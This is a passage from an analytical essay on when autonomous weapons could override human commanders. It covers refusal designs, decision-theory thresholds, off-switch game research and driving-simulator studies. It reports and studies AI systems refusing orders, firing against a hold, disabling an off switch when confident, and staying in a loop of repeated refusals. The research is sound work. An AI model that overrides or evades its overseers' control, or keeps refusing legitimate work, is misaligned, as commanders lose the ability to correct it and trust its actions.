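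The published prototype covers the steps before the mission but not the two-person reversal. To test it, an experimenter played a new user and tried to set up two missions, the cemetery case and one based on a video in which a helicopter pilot is told to kill a wounded man. The program showed the relevant constraints both times. This is evidence that the screens work, but the test did not show whether operators would read them carefully or obey the law more often, which the team was still investigating. Arkin said he had received little feedback from the Pentagon and did not know whether it would use the system.

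### Shorter lists of rules

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, thought the governor tried to do too much. Their alternative, minimally-just AI, would use a short, fixed list of things to avoid: protective symbols such as the red cross, protected places, and signs of surrender, including radio beacons. People would choose the target as they do now. If the weapon then detected something on the list that the planners had not expected in the target area, it would abandon the order and take a failsafe action.

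The weapon turns away only from protective symbols that its planners did not expect. Suppose planners know that a clinic stands near an arms depot and have lawfully approved a strike with a small bomb. The weapon would detect the clinic's red cross and carry on, because the planners had already accounted for it. It would turn away if it detected a cross on the depot's own roof. The rule leaves legal judgment with the planners and guards against what they did not know. It is also part of Galliott and Scholz's reply to critics who worry about fake crosses, since planners who have recognised a fake can tell the weapon to expect it. The design guards much less well against malice, because planners could deliberately list a real hospital as expected. They could also do so by mistake.

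Galliott and Scholz prefer the short list for several reasons:

- Full legal reasoning has to settle conflicts between rules, and each conflict is another chance to introduce a fatal error.
- People would struggle to question or explain the decisions of a complex learning system.
- Operators who relied on such a system might lose their own skill in making moral decisions.
- A small, disposable weapon may not be able to carry the necessary computer.

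They also thought that AI capable of full legal reasoning was a distant and uncertain goal. That argument is weaker now because AI has advanced enormously since 2018, but a short rule is still much easier to test than a long one.

Galliott and Scholz's list may not cover all the strikes that they suggest such a weapon might prevent. Their opening examples include a missile that hits a Red Cross building and a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses. The list would cover the Red Cross building, but it does not obviously cover the train, which carries no protective emblem, and the bridge might still be a lawful target. Deciding whether to break off that attack means weighing the passengers' lives against the value of the bridge, which is the sort of reasoning that they wanted to avoid.

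Their proposal also lacks three parts of a complete override condition, namely a required level of certainty, a way for a human to reverse the override, and a place for a diverted bomb to land. It does include a log for later review. They want states to publish the software and training images, and to make the function a recommended standard in the legal reviews that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

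Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed fourteen switch rules. Each time the weapon observes a target, it creates a time-stamped record, or "codified key", which activates one of the rules. A mistaken-abort rule makes a missile break off its attack if the "man planting a road-side bomb" turns out to be a toddler playing marbles. Other rules protect targets who surrender, apply a ceasefire's timetable, or disarm a weapon that has broken down.

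In Musandu's design, if an observation activates two rules at once, the weapon cancels both and waits for a new observation. This is a sensible default for a ground robot but a poor one for a missile seconds from impact. The rules also allow the weapon to do more than withhold fire. One lets it attack the source of hostile action, and another lets it attack something whose behaviour it has learned to classify as hostile. If a mission normally required human approval to fire, either rule would let the weapon override that requirement. The paper contains no code or tests.

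### Robot rules of engagement

Grimal and Pollard want the machine to judge far more. Under their "robot rules of engagement", a military AI first authenticates an order. It then checks repeatedly whether the target is military, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. A further stage compares the order with treaties, military manuals and national policy, and looks for signs that the officer acted out of revenge or self-preservation.

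If the order fails any test, the AI can refuse it in three ways. In a *passive refusal*, it tells the officer what is wrong and lets the officer give a similar order again. In an *active refusal*, it rejects the order immediately but still accepts similar ones later. In a *preventative refusal*, it rejects the order and blocks similar ones in future. An order that passes every test must go ahead.

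Having the AI look for the motive behind an order is the weakest part of the design. An order can be lawful or unlawful whether the officer giving it is angry or calm. Grimal and Pollard suggest that a conflict with the rules of engagement could reveal that an order is motivated by revenge, but the AI could then refuse the order because of that conflict, without guessing the motive.

They work through four scenarios:

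- **A landmine.** It explodes when enough weight presses on it, and has no means of refusing. Grimal and Pollard use it to show what their design would add.
- **A fighter pilot.** The pilot decides to shoot down an enemy aircraft, but the AI knows that falling debris could hit troops or civilians below. It gives a passive or active refusal. In a fast fight it might skip the comparison with wider rules and policy.
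- **An interrogation.** An AI at headquarters orders a humanoid robot to obtain information "by any means necessary". The robot must refuse to torture anyone, even if its own country's military manual permits it, because international law ranks above the manual.
- **A nuclear launch.** A president orders a nuclear attack during a war, and communications then fail. An AI aboard a submarine has to assess the order.

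In the nuclear case, Grimal and Pollard say the AI should intercept the order, at least until more information arrives, if it calculates that another weapon would achieve a similar result. But they give the AI the least power in this case, where a mistake would be worst. They recommend only a passive refusal, which they compare to a gut feeling, because they think strategic decisions should stay with humans. The commander could still launch. They also suggest that the AI might treat the civilian harm as acceptable if strategic command had authorised it.

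That may be the right choice, since a false refusal could also undermine a country's nuclear deterrent. But it fits poorly with Grimal and Pollard's broader claim that commanders should respect a machine's refusal to follow orders. They are more persuasive on where to put the check. A launch order goes to several recipients, and one crew might refuse while another fires, so they would place an AI as close as possible to the person who gives the order.

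### Instructions written before contact is lost

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an *advance control directive*, which would set out what an autonomous system should do during a period when humans cannot intervene. The idea comes from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow down fast simulated events, such as a missile attack, and speed up slow ones, such as a long undersea patrol, so that people could follow each decision. The directive would record the permitted missions, the conditions in which the system may operate, the commander's attitude to risk, the people responsible and which data to keep. Planners would also have to consider inaction, for example whether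 an uncrewed vessel should reveal its position to help people on a stranded boat.

The system could not depart from the directive, so it could override a command only under conditions written there. The directive could contain permission to attack as easily as an instruction to hold. Devitt does not recommend any particular use, but argues that any autonomous weapon a state considers justified should have such a directive. Commanders would bear responsibility only if they had the relevant facts. A commander who signed after a selective briefing would be like a patient who consented after misleading advice.

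Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and few conversations cover all the possibilities. Devitt responds that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a small set of functions. But restricting the machine does not make the enemy or the civilians more predictable. Another weakness of the analogy is that patients accept risks to themselves, while commanders would mostly accept risks to other people.

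*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a more technical version of advance instructions. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture covers AI agents of all kinds, including military ones. A planner writes a mission plan in the usual military format and attaches a machine-readable clause to the relevant paragraphs. Each clause states a condition, what it permits or forbids, and whom the system must notify. The officer who approves the plan signs it cryptographically, which leaves a record of who set the limits.

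Before each action, a component called the legal interlock checks it against the clauses and can allow it, deny it or refer it to a named commander. Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional mountain rescue drone. A chip inside the drone stores four of the clauses and blocks any manoeuvre outside them, even after the radio link drops. If headquarters cancels the mission while the link is down, the drone stops once the link returns. Until then, it may act only within the limits of the plan.

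This design handles expiry and lost links better than the others. The weapon's permission would end at a set time or boundary, so it would not have to infer what a loss of contact meant. The plan can also require several officers to approve chosen types of attack through separate systems, so that one hacked component could not authorise force. This resembles Arkin's two-person rule, but it applies before any attack of that type, not just after a refusal.

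Fixed clauses are good at checking a clock or a boundary, but they can identify a hospital only as well as the camera and recognition software can. The interlock can reject data whose origin it cannot verify, but it would accept a genuine image of a fake red cross. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list testing as unfinished work, so the rescue drone illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it would work in combat.

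### Can anyone write proportionality as a rule?

Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so critics conclude that no one can turn the comparison the law requires between them into a rule for software.

The ethical governor shows that a rule is possible, though not that it would be a good one. In the prototype, each target has a military importance rating from 1 to 5. The governor accepts no collateral damage for a target at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. Arkin's team invented these values for the demonstration. They treat no amount of harm as excessive for the most important targets, although the duty to cancel an excessive attack covers those too. Whoever rates the target makes most of the moral judgment, and the software applies it.

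Grimal and Pollard reply that people and objects can ultimately be given numerical values, and must be if machines are to assess proportionality at all. Their reply doesn't explain where the right numbers would come from. Devitt treats proportionality as a judgment each commander must make, within the legal standard of what a reasonable military commander would decide. Musandu also leaves the overall judgment to humans.

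The objection has limited force against overrides that withhold fire, because a commander can set a cautious limit on harm in advance and order another strike if the limit proves too low. An override to fire has no such margin for error. The weapon would have to judge the harm acceptable when a commander may have ordered it to hold because the harm was unacceptable. None of these designs shows how software could make that judgment reliably.

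### Are some moral questions impossible for a computer?

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) made a more fundamental objection in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They described a situation in which one choice is clearly right, but no computer program can always find it.

In a scenario from Englert and colleagues, an untrustworthy engineer gives a robot guard the complete code she has written for a railway switch. The robot must release her if the software is safe, and detain her if any possible input would make it send a train towards workers on a closed track. The robot has all the information, and nothing happens by chance. Englert and colleagues proved that no program can make the right decision in every such case, even if the engineer promises that her software always runs quickly.

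The proof rests on the halting problem, a classic problem in computer science, which is to predict whether any given program will eventually stop. If a program, P, could always do this, someone could write another program, Q, that takes the code of any program and uses P to predict what that program would do when run on its own code. Q would then run forever if P predicts that the program will stop, and stop if P predicts that it will run forever. When run on its own code, Q would do the opposite of what P predicts, so P cannot exist.

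Englert and colleagues call their example artificial and make no claim about whether a human guard would do better. An override condition usually involves a much easier question about one scene, with limited sensor data and a deadline. The governor's prototype checks a finite list of true-or-false statements, so the check always ends and the halting problem does not arise, though the answer may still be wrong if a camera misreads the scene.

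The proof also allows for a cautious program that can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". Such a program could avoid ever approving unsafe software, but it would sometimes reject safe software. In a weapon, the default action after an "unknown" would determine who suffers the consequences.

The result matters more for the people who inspect a weapon's software. Englert and colleagues imagine a defence ministry that buys many components from one foreign company and wants to check all the code for sabotage. No tool could do that for every possible program. Engineers can avoid this problem by writing the override in a restricted form, with no open-ended loops, so that inspectors can examine every path through it. This is much more practical for an override based on a short list of protected symbols than for one that relies on an AI to interpret treaties, military manuals and an officer's motives.

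### How the designs compare

None of the designs sets a numerical threshold for how certain a weapon must be before it refuses an order, and only some let people reverse a mistaken refusal.

| Design | Trigger | Certainty and sources | Limits and expiry | Default action | Human reversal | Record | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor and responsibility advisor | The attack matches a prohibition, or no order requires it | Threshold for identifying the target; can draw on outside intelligence | Kill zones and rules for each mission | Hold fire, report and replan | Two people can permit fire; one can stop it | Report to lawyers and international authorities | Simulated attacks and a trial of the screens used before a mission |
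| Minimally-just AI | Unexpected protected symbol, place or sign of surrender | No figure | Target area | Abandon the order for a failsafe action | None described | Log | Written proposal |
| Codified switch rules | An observation activates one of fourteen rules | Thresholds set before the mission | Ceasefire timetable | Varies by rule; wait if two rules conflict | No set procedure | Archive of observations | Written outline |
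| Robot rules of engagement | The order fails a legal or policy test | No figure | Checks continue until the order is complete | One of three kinds of refusal | The officer can give a similar order after a passive or active refusal | None described | Four imagined scenarios |
| Advance control directives | Situations that the commander describes beforehand | Depends on the directive | Set period, missions and conditions | Follow the directive | None while out of contact | Data for review after the mission | Written proposal |
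| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | The action falls outside the mission plan | Fixed clauses and data of verified origin | Area, period and types of target | Deny the action or refer it to a commander | Commander decides referred cases | Log of decisions and approvals | Fictional rescue mission |

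## Decision theory: error costs, thresholds and irreversible actions

Decision theory can provide the numerical threshold that the published designs lack, once someone has compared the harm of striking a protected target with the harm of missing a lawful one. Similar reasoning can show when a weapon should wait and when it should leave the decision to a person. The harm values and error rates in the weapon examples here are invented to illustrate the method.

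### The threshold for holding fire

Suppose a commander has ordered a strike, and the weapon's software puts the probability that the target is protected at p. Let W be the cost of a wrongful strike and M the cost of missing a lawful one. Striking has an expected cost of p × W, and holding fire has an expected cost of (1 − p) × M. Holding fire is therefore the better choice when

p > M / (M + W)

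If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a missed lawful one, the weapon should hold fire when the chance that a strike is wrongful exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. It should therefore hold fire at a 5% chance of hitting a hospital, even though the target is very probably lawful. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also shows that such a decision depends on a single ratio of costs, so nobody has to choose a unit for them.

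The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a threshold how bad a planner considers each error. The hypothetical munition that looks for a red cross diverts only when its score is high enough to be right at least 95 times in 100. If that figure held in combat, a planner who chose that threshold to minimize the total harm from errors would have to believe that missing a command post was 19 times as bad as bombing a hospital.

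### The threshold for firing against a hold

For an override to fire, the probability that the target is lawful must exceed W / (M + W). With the same costs this is 20/21, or about 95%.

Suppose instead that the object may be a missile approaching a crewed ship, and that failing to fire at a real missile carries a loss of 50. The threshold falls to 20/70, or about 29%, so the ship's gun would fire at some objects that were more likely to be protected than not.

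This result depends on W staying at 20. If the object might instead be an airliner with 200 people aboard, W might be 1,000, and the threshold would rise back to about 95%. A rule that uses the same W for every protected object could therefore be badly wrong. The law's rule on doubt may also forbid a shot that the formula allows.

### What a human order adds

A 4.8% chance that a target is protected is the same as a 95.2% chance that it is lawful, so the two formulas give the same answer whether the commander said "attack" or "hold". That would make the command irrelevant. But the command matters, partly because it is evidence, since the commander may know something that the sensors have missed.

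Suppose the software estimates a 97% probability that a target is lawful, and the commander then orders a hold. Commanders have previously ordered holds on 60% of protected targets and 5% of lawful ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, the chance that the target is lawful falls to 73%. Before the order, the probability was high enough for the weapon to fire, but it no longer is. For the incoming missile, however, 73% is well above the 29% threshold.

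Designers could also count disobedience as a cost, because commanders need weapons whose behaviour they can predict. If departing from an order costs 1, the threshold for holding fire doubles to 9.5%. In ordinary attacks, the threshold for firing against a hold rises to 100%, so even this modest cost rules out such firing. In the missile case, where the weapon is defending a ship, that threshold rises only from 29% to 30%.

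### Why most stops can be wrong

A detector can be accurate and still stop mostly lawful attacks. If 50 of 10,000 ordered strikes are on protected objects, a detector that catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm for 2% of the lawful targets will stop 45 strikes correctly and 199 wrongly. Only about 18% of its stops are correct, because lawful targets are so much more common.

A second detection, with the same error rates and independent of the first, raises this figure to about 91%.

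| Rule | Protected targets struck | Lawful strikes stopped | Stops that are right | Total cost (W = 20, M = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 50 | 0 | None made | 1,000 |
| Stop after one detection | 5 | 199 | 18% | 299 |
| Stop only if both agree | 9.5 on average | 4 | 91% | 194 |

Stopping on a single detection is justified even though only 18% of such stops are correct, because 18% is far above the 4.8% threshold. The single detector removes most of the loss from errors. Requiring detectors to agree reduces that loss further under the weights assumed here, but it nearly doubles the number of protected targets struck. If a wrongful strike were more than about 43 times as bad as a missed one, stopping after a single detection would be better.

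Base rates are a more serious problem when the weapon overrides an order to hold fire. If commanders seldom give that order by mistake, most alarms about a mistaken hold will be false, and each false alarm could lead the weapon to kill someone.

The 91% also assumes that the invented munition's two programs err independently, but both use the same camera. If they always made the same errors, the second would add nothing and the figure would stay at 18%. If even one false alarm in ten had a cause that fooled both, such as a red awning, the figure would drop to about 63%. An enemy who painted false crosses would create more of these shared errors. Elkan points out that programs that wrongly assume independence tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, though they often still rank cases correctly. Engineers can therefore set the threshold by checking how often each score proves right,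 which takes many tests when protected targets are rare.

How often an alarm is right also depends on the proportion of targets that are protected. Suppose half the munition's test images showed a red cross and its alarms were right 95% of the time. In combat, with 50 protected targets in every 10,000, the same alarms would be right only about 9% of the time. Elkan proved a general formula for adjusting probabilities when the proportions change. It assumes that protected and lawful targets each look the same in combat as they did in the tests.

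The hypothetical munition would therefore divert when the probability that its target is protected reaches about 9%, which is a much more sensible threshold than 95%. But its designers would have arrived at this threshold by luck unless they had estimated how common protected targets were.

Such estimates can differ widely. In an investigation described by Just Security, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal examined over 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The one-in-five figure is not the rate of strikes on protected targets, since some of the victims were near a lawful target. But if protected objects made up 5% of targets rather than 0.5%, a stop by the single detector would be right about 70% of the time.

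### When waiting is worth it

The formulas so far assume that the weapon must choose immediately. Often it could wait, gather more information and still fire later, but nobody can recall a shot once it is fired.

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Claude Henry studied this kind of problem for land. An owner who leaves land wild can still develop it later, but cannot restore it once it is developed. *Option value* is the extra value of keeping the choice open.

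Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives option value over two periods. An owner who ignores future learning picks the choice with the higher average benefit. An owner who expects to learn before deciding can make the better choice in each possible future, so their average benefit is never lower. The difference between the two averages is the option value.

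Suppose a drone finds a vehicle with a 4% chance of being an ambulance. This is below the 4.8% threshold, so if the drone had to decide now, it should fire. Firing has an expected cost of 0.04 × 20, or 0.8. If five minutes of circling would show for certain what the vehicle is, the only risk in waiting is that a lawful target escapes. Waiting is better as long as the chance of escape is below about 83%.

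With an incoming missile, a missed shot counts as a loss of 50 instead of 1. By the same calculation, waiting is then better only if the chance of losing the shot is below about 1.7%. Both options in a decision can have irreversible costs, as OECD guidance notes, and a hit on the ship is as irreversible as a shot at an airliner.

Fisher stresses that waiting is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something and can still act on it. A drone circling above thick cloud may collect no new information while its target drives away.

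Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. A guided munition, however, often has to fly closer to its target to see it clearly. Its irreversible step is passing the last point from which it can safely divert, rather than launching. The final check in a rule for withholding fire should therefore come as late as a reliable diversion allows.

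### When a machine should leave the decision to a person

Another way to learn is to ask someone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. The robot tries to serve the person but is unsure whether the action would do good or harm. The person knows which, and approves the action only if it would not do harm.

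Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that under these assumptions the robot never does worse by asking, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The gain from asking is the smaller of the expected benefit from cases where the action is good and the expected harm from cases where it is bad. For the drone these are 0.96 and 0.8, so asking is worth 0.8. This equals the value of waiting for a perfect view at no risk of escape, because the person's answer also gives perfect information. A weapon with such a commander would have no reason for either kind of override.

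The result weakens when people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They add that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch and learn what it needs before deciding. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to any pattern of beliefs and human error.

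Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, showed how little error it can take. A digital assistant is 90% sure that its owner would like a certain hotel. If the owner's answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant expects to do better by booking without asking. The same method gives very different results for the two weapon cases:

- The drone should ask unless the person's answers are wrong more than about 45% of the time.
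- The ship's gun should ask only if they are wrong less than about 1.6% of the time, even if asking causes no delay.

Neth argues that this undermines much of the appeal of the off-switch game. Designers hoped they would not need to specify a machine's goals perfectly, because it would defer to people anyway. But if human signals can mislead the machine, its deference depends on its initial beliefs, which are probably as hard to get right as its goals. A munition whose software assumed that most recall messages were fake would ignore a real one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are error-prone, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Overconfident recognition software can therefore make a weapon less obedient as well as less accurate.

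These models describe machines that select the action with the highest expected value. A weapon with a fixed override condition does not make that calculation, but the people who write the condition must decide in advance how far to trust the operator.

### When each side knows something different

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code fits. Code for the new system crashes the old one, but code for the old system does little harm on the new one.

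The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks, and 1.75 if it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code. Acting without approval can therefore be best even when the person is perfectly rational.

Garber and colleagues also proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone. In war, the commander may have heard an enemy unit surrender by radio while the munition's camera has detected a red cross, so neither knows everything relevant. Sending the commander everything the camera has recorded would justify giving the commander the final decision, if there were time to study it. Sending only some of it might not, because Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or the machine less, made it best for the machine to defer less often.

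### Learning what the commander wants

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of orders. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that does not serve it. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible learner does at least as well on average as a robot that obeys every order. It behaves exactly like the obedient robot only if the person never makes a mistake.

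The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person. In simulations, robots whose models left out things the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors erred towards obedience and still did better than a blindly obedient one. A weapon whose model left out ceasefires might treat every hold order during a truce as a mistake. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

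They also propose a way to detect a faulty model. The robot obeys every order during a trial period while its software records how often it would have disobeyed a person's first order. A high rate suggests that the model is missing something, in which case the robot should keep obeying. Armies could adapt this by running a refusal function during exercises, without letting it block orders, and investigating each order it would have refused.

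The model is less helpful against a malicious commander because it assumes that the robot and the person share the same goal. A robot that learned from someone who wanted to bomb hospitals would learn to help bomb them. Rules that protect hospitals therefore need to be set in advance, not inferred from orders.

### Warning or acting

A machine could warn the person before it takes over a decision. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared warning the driver with taking over in two cases: a driver who fails to brake and one who starts an unsafe lane change.

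A warning prevents an accident only if the computer recognises the danger, correctly judges what the driver is doing, and the driver responds in time. Inagaki and Sheridan multiply the probabilities of these three events to get the chance that a warning works. Automatic action doesn't depend on the driver's response, so it prevents at least as many accidents as a warning. Wrong interventions are just as likely as wrong warnings but can do more harm, as when a car brakes for no reason and another hits it from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that a computer sometimes needs to take authority from a driver without being asked.

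Their formulas leave out the harm that each kind of error causes, but the 10,000 strikes can be used to estimate it. Suppose the munition warns an officer instead of diverting, and officers call off one lawful strike in ten after a false warning. Warning is then better than diverting automatically only if officers stop the strike in time after more than about 80% of correct warnings. Officers with less than twenty seconds to study an image might not reach that rate, though officers watching a slow drone probably could.

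Inagaki and Sheridan also distinguish *hard protection*, which the driver cannot overcome, from *soft protection*, such as a steering wheel that becomes stiffer but still turns if the driver pushes harder. The ethical governor's two-person reversal is a form of soft protection.

The comparison with cars is closest for overrides that withhold fire, since braking a car and diverting a weapon both interrupt something dangerous. It is weaker for an interceptor that fires because its operator is slow, since a false alarm could lead it to destroy an airliner. Inagaki and Sheridan also assume that the computer's judgments of the traffic and of the driver fail independently. Jamming could break this assumption for a weapon by disrupting both its navigation and the operator's messages.

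### Refusing again and again

A weapon that refuses correctly can still leave a commander stuck. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a person with a guide dog. The person knows which actions reach the goal but cannot tell which actions are harmful. The dog can, and may block any action. The best strategies lead to the goal when a safe route exists, but otherwise the pair can fall into a *safety trap*, in which the dog keeps preventing harm and the person never reaches the goal.

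The dog in this model earns a point for every harmful action it blocks, so it gains by staying in the trap. Software that counted refusals as successes could have the same fault. It might reject one attack after another on an arms depot beside a clinic without reporting that a smaller bomb would spare the clinic. Hornig and Mirsky also assume that the dog never makes mistakes and that its surroundings do not change, but neither is true in war.

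*The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI system that chooses whether to act or ask, where a person can intervene only if it asks. Nobody could correct a weapon built this way when it was confident and wrong. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that people need to make the final decision in at least some situations, because machines that refuse orders are sometimes mistaken too.

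### Can anyone put a price on a life?

Any fixed threshold for holding fire implies a ratio between how bad the two possible errors are. Holding fire once the chance that the target is protected reaches 1% implies that a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a missed lawful one, and a 5% threshold implies 19 times. This is the usual reply to the many people who would object to such arithmetic because lives have no price. Leaving the ratio unstated also makes mistakes like the munition's 95% harder to notice.

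But the reply shows only how a rule trades one error against another, not why anyone chose the rule. A court may require proof beyond reasonable doubt without having quantified the harm of convicting an innocent person. Similarly, someone might think that attackers owe every person a certain level of care, whatever they would gain by attacking.

*Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque, 2012) criticises the "Balancing Approach", under which the certainty a soldier needs varies with the military and humanitarian stakes. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) proposes that the evidence should at least make it more likely than not that the target is a combatant. If this 50% threshold were derived from error costs, it would treat killing a civilian as no worse than missing a combatant, which few people would accept. It avoids that implication if it is a minimum that applies before anyone weighs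 costs. If extended to objects, the minimum would forbid the ship's gun from firing at a probability of 29%, however great the danger to the crew.

A stricter view would refuse to trade civilian lives for military advantage at all. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for a kind of utility in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. If civilian lives had this priority, the probability threshold for holding fire would be zero, and the weapon would never fire because sensors never remove all doubt. The priority also wouldn't settle the choice between a ship's crew and an airliner's passengers, since there are lives on both sides.

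The objection is stronger against using one number everywhere. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that a single level of "certain enough" does not reflect how armies choose targets. American practice has used different standards in different places. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* describes the stricter standard, near certainty, as applying in some circumstances, including outside active war zones. Neither "reasonable certainty" nor "near certainty" specifies a number, but software needs one, so if commanders specify only "near certainty", a programmer will choose the ratio.

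## Experiments and surveys on machines that overrule people

An override is worth having only if the machine is often right when the person is wrong. How often that happens depends partly on how well people judge under time pressure and how they respond when a machine disagrees. Researchers have studied both, mostly using driving simulators and pictures of aircraft.

### Accepting or rejecting a machine's advice

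People who check a machine's advice may rely on it more than its accuracy justifies (*automation bias*) or reject it despite evidence that the machine is reliable (*algorithm aversion*). Automation bias makes human approval a weaker safeguard, and algorithm aversion could lead officers to reverse a weapon's correct refusals.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. An adviser, described as an AI or a human analyst, then recommended an answer that was right or wrong at random. Participants could change their own answer, and did so in 23% of the rounds with advice.

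People who knew least about AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to defer. Deferring was sometimes reasonable, since participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the comparison group. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing,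 while the comparison group changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right compared with 52% for the public. The difference in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this. They suggest that military education helps, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time.

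Kahn and colleagues found no such difference in algorithm aversion. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of their rounds, and the public did so in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate the aversion. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Random advice should contradict about half of all answers, which would leave roughly 260 such rounds for the cadets, but the analysis has 516, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. If it included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, many of the apparent rejections were cadets keeping an answer that was already right.

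During practice, with no time pressure, the cadets misidentified 23% of the aircraft. As a rough guide, by the calculation based on Neth's analysis, the drone that finds a possible ambulance should still ask a person who errs that often, but the ship's gun facing a possible missile should not. A trained air defence crew would presumably do better than students who had just learned the task.

The experiment could not measure what people do when a machine gives no advice. This matters for a weapon that can refuse a command, because a commander might assume that no hospital is at the target if the weapon does not refuse.

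### Warnings, resistance and takeover

Experiments with simulated cars come closer to an override that withholds fire, because the car can physically stop a person from doing something dangerous. Researchers at the University of Tsukuba in Japan compared warnings, soft protection that the driver can overcome, and hard protection that the driver cannot.

Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* reports one of these comparisons, in which drivers tried to change lanes in four situations. Each situation was tried ten times without help, ten times with a warning and ten times with a steering wheel that became slightly stiffer. Drivers crashed in 18 of the 40 trials without help, 4 of the 40 with a warning and 2 of the 40 with the stiffer wheel. All four crashes after a warning happened in the most dangerous situation, where every unaided driver crashed and nobody crashed with the stiffer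 wheel.

The stiffer wheel failed when a driver apparently misunderstood it. Two vehicles were approaching from behind, one visible in the mirror and one in the blind spot. Itoh thinks the driver believed the wheel was reacting to the visible vehicle. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, similarly concluded that mistaken reasoning can weaken soft protection. An officer could make the same error with a weapon that reported only that it had refused. For example, planners might have already accounted for a clinic beside the target. If the weapon then refused because it detected a cross on the target itself, the officer might assume it had detected the clinic and order it to resume. A useful refusal would therefore show what the weapon detected and where.

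Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared systems that resist the driver's steering with systems that take it over completely. In one experiment, the systems could detect all the hazards. In another, with different drivers, the systems were not designed to detect two of the three hazards.

| Support | Crashes when the system could detect every hazard | Crashes when it could not |
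|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 40 | Not tested |
| Stiffer steering wheel | 10 of 40 | 39 of 96 |
| Full takeover of steering | 0 of 40 | 43 of 96 |
| Takeover for blind-spot hazards, stiffer wheel for others | 5 of 40 | Not tested |

Takeover prevented every crash when the system could detect the hazard, but was no better than resistance when it could not. In one case with an undetectable hazard, the driver or the system abandoned a lane change to avoid a car in the blind spot, and then the car in front stopped suddenly. A munition that avoids a hospital could fail in the same way if people had moved into the field where it was meant to land.

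The mixed system took control only when the driver could not see the hazard. Drivers trusted it more than full takeover, but they crashed more often with it. This is some evidence for letting a machine make the final decision only where it can detect something the person cannot, although each group had just ten drivers.

Training also seemed to help. Muslim and Itoh tested 42 drivers in four weekly sessions. The drivers crashed in 77 of 168 trials in the first session, when they had no help, and in 26 in the second, when they used the mixed system. After practical training, they crashed in 8 trials in the third session and none in the fourth. The study had no comparison group without training, so some of the improvement may have come from meeting similar hazards again.

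### How people react when a machine intervenes

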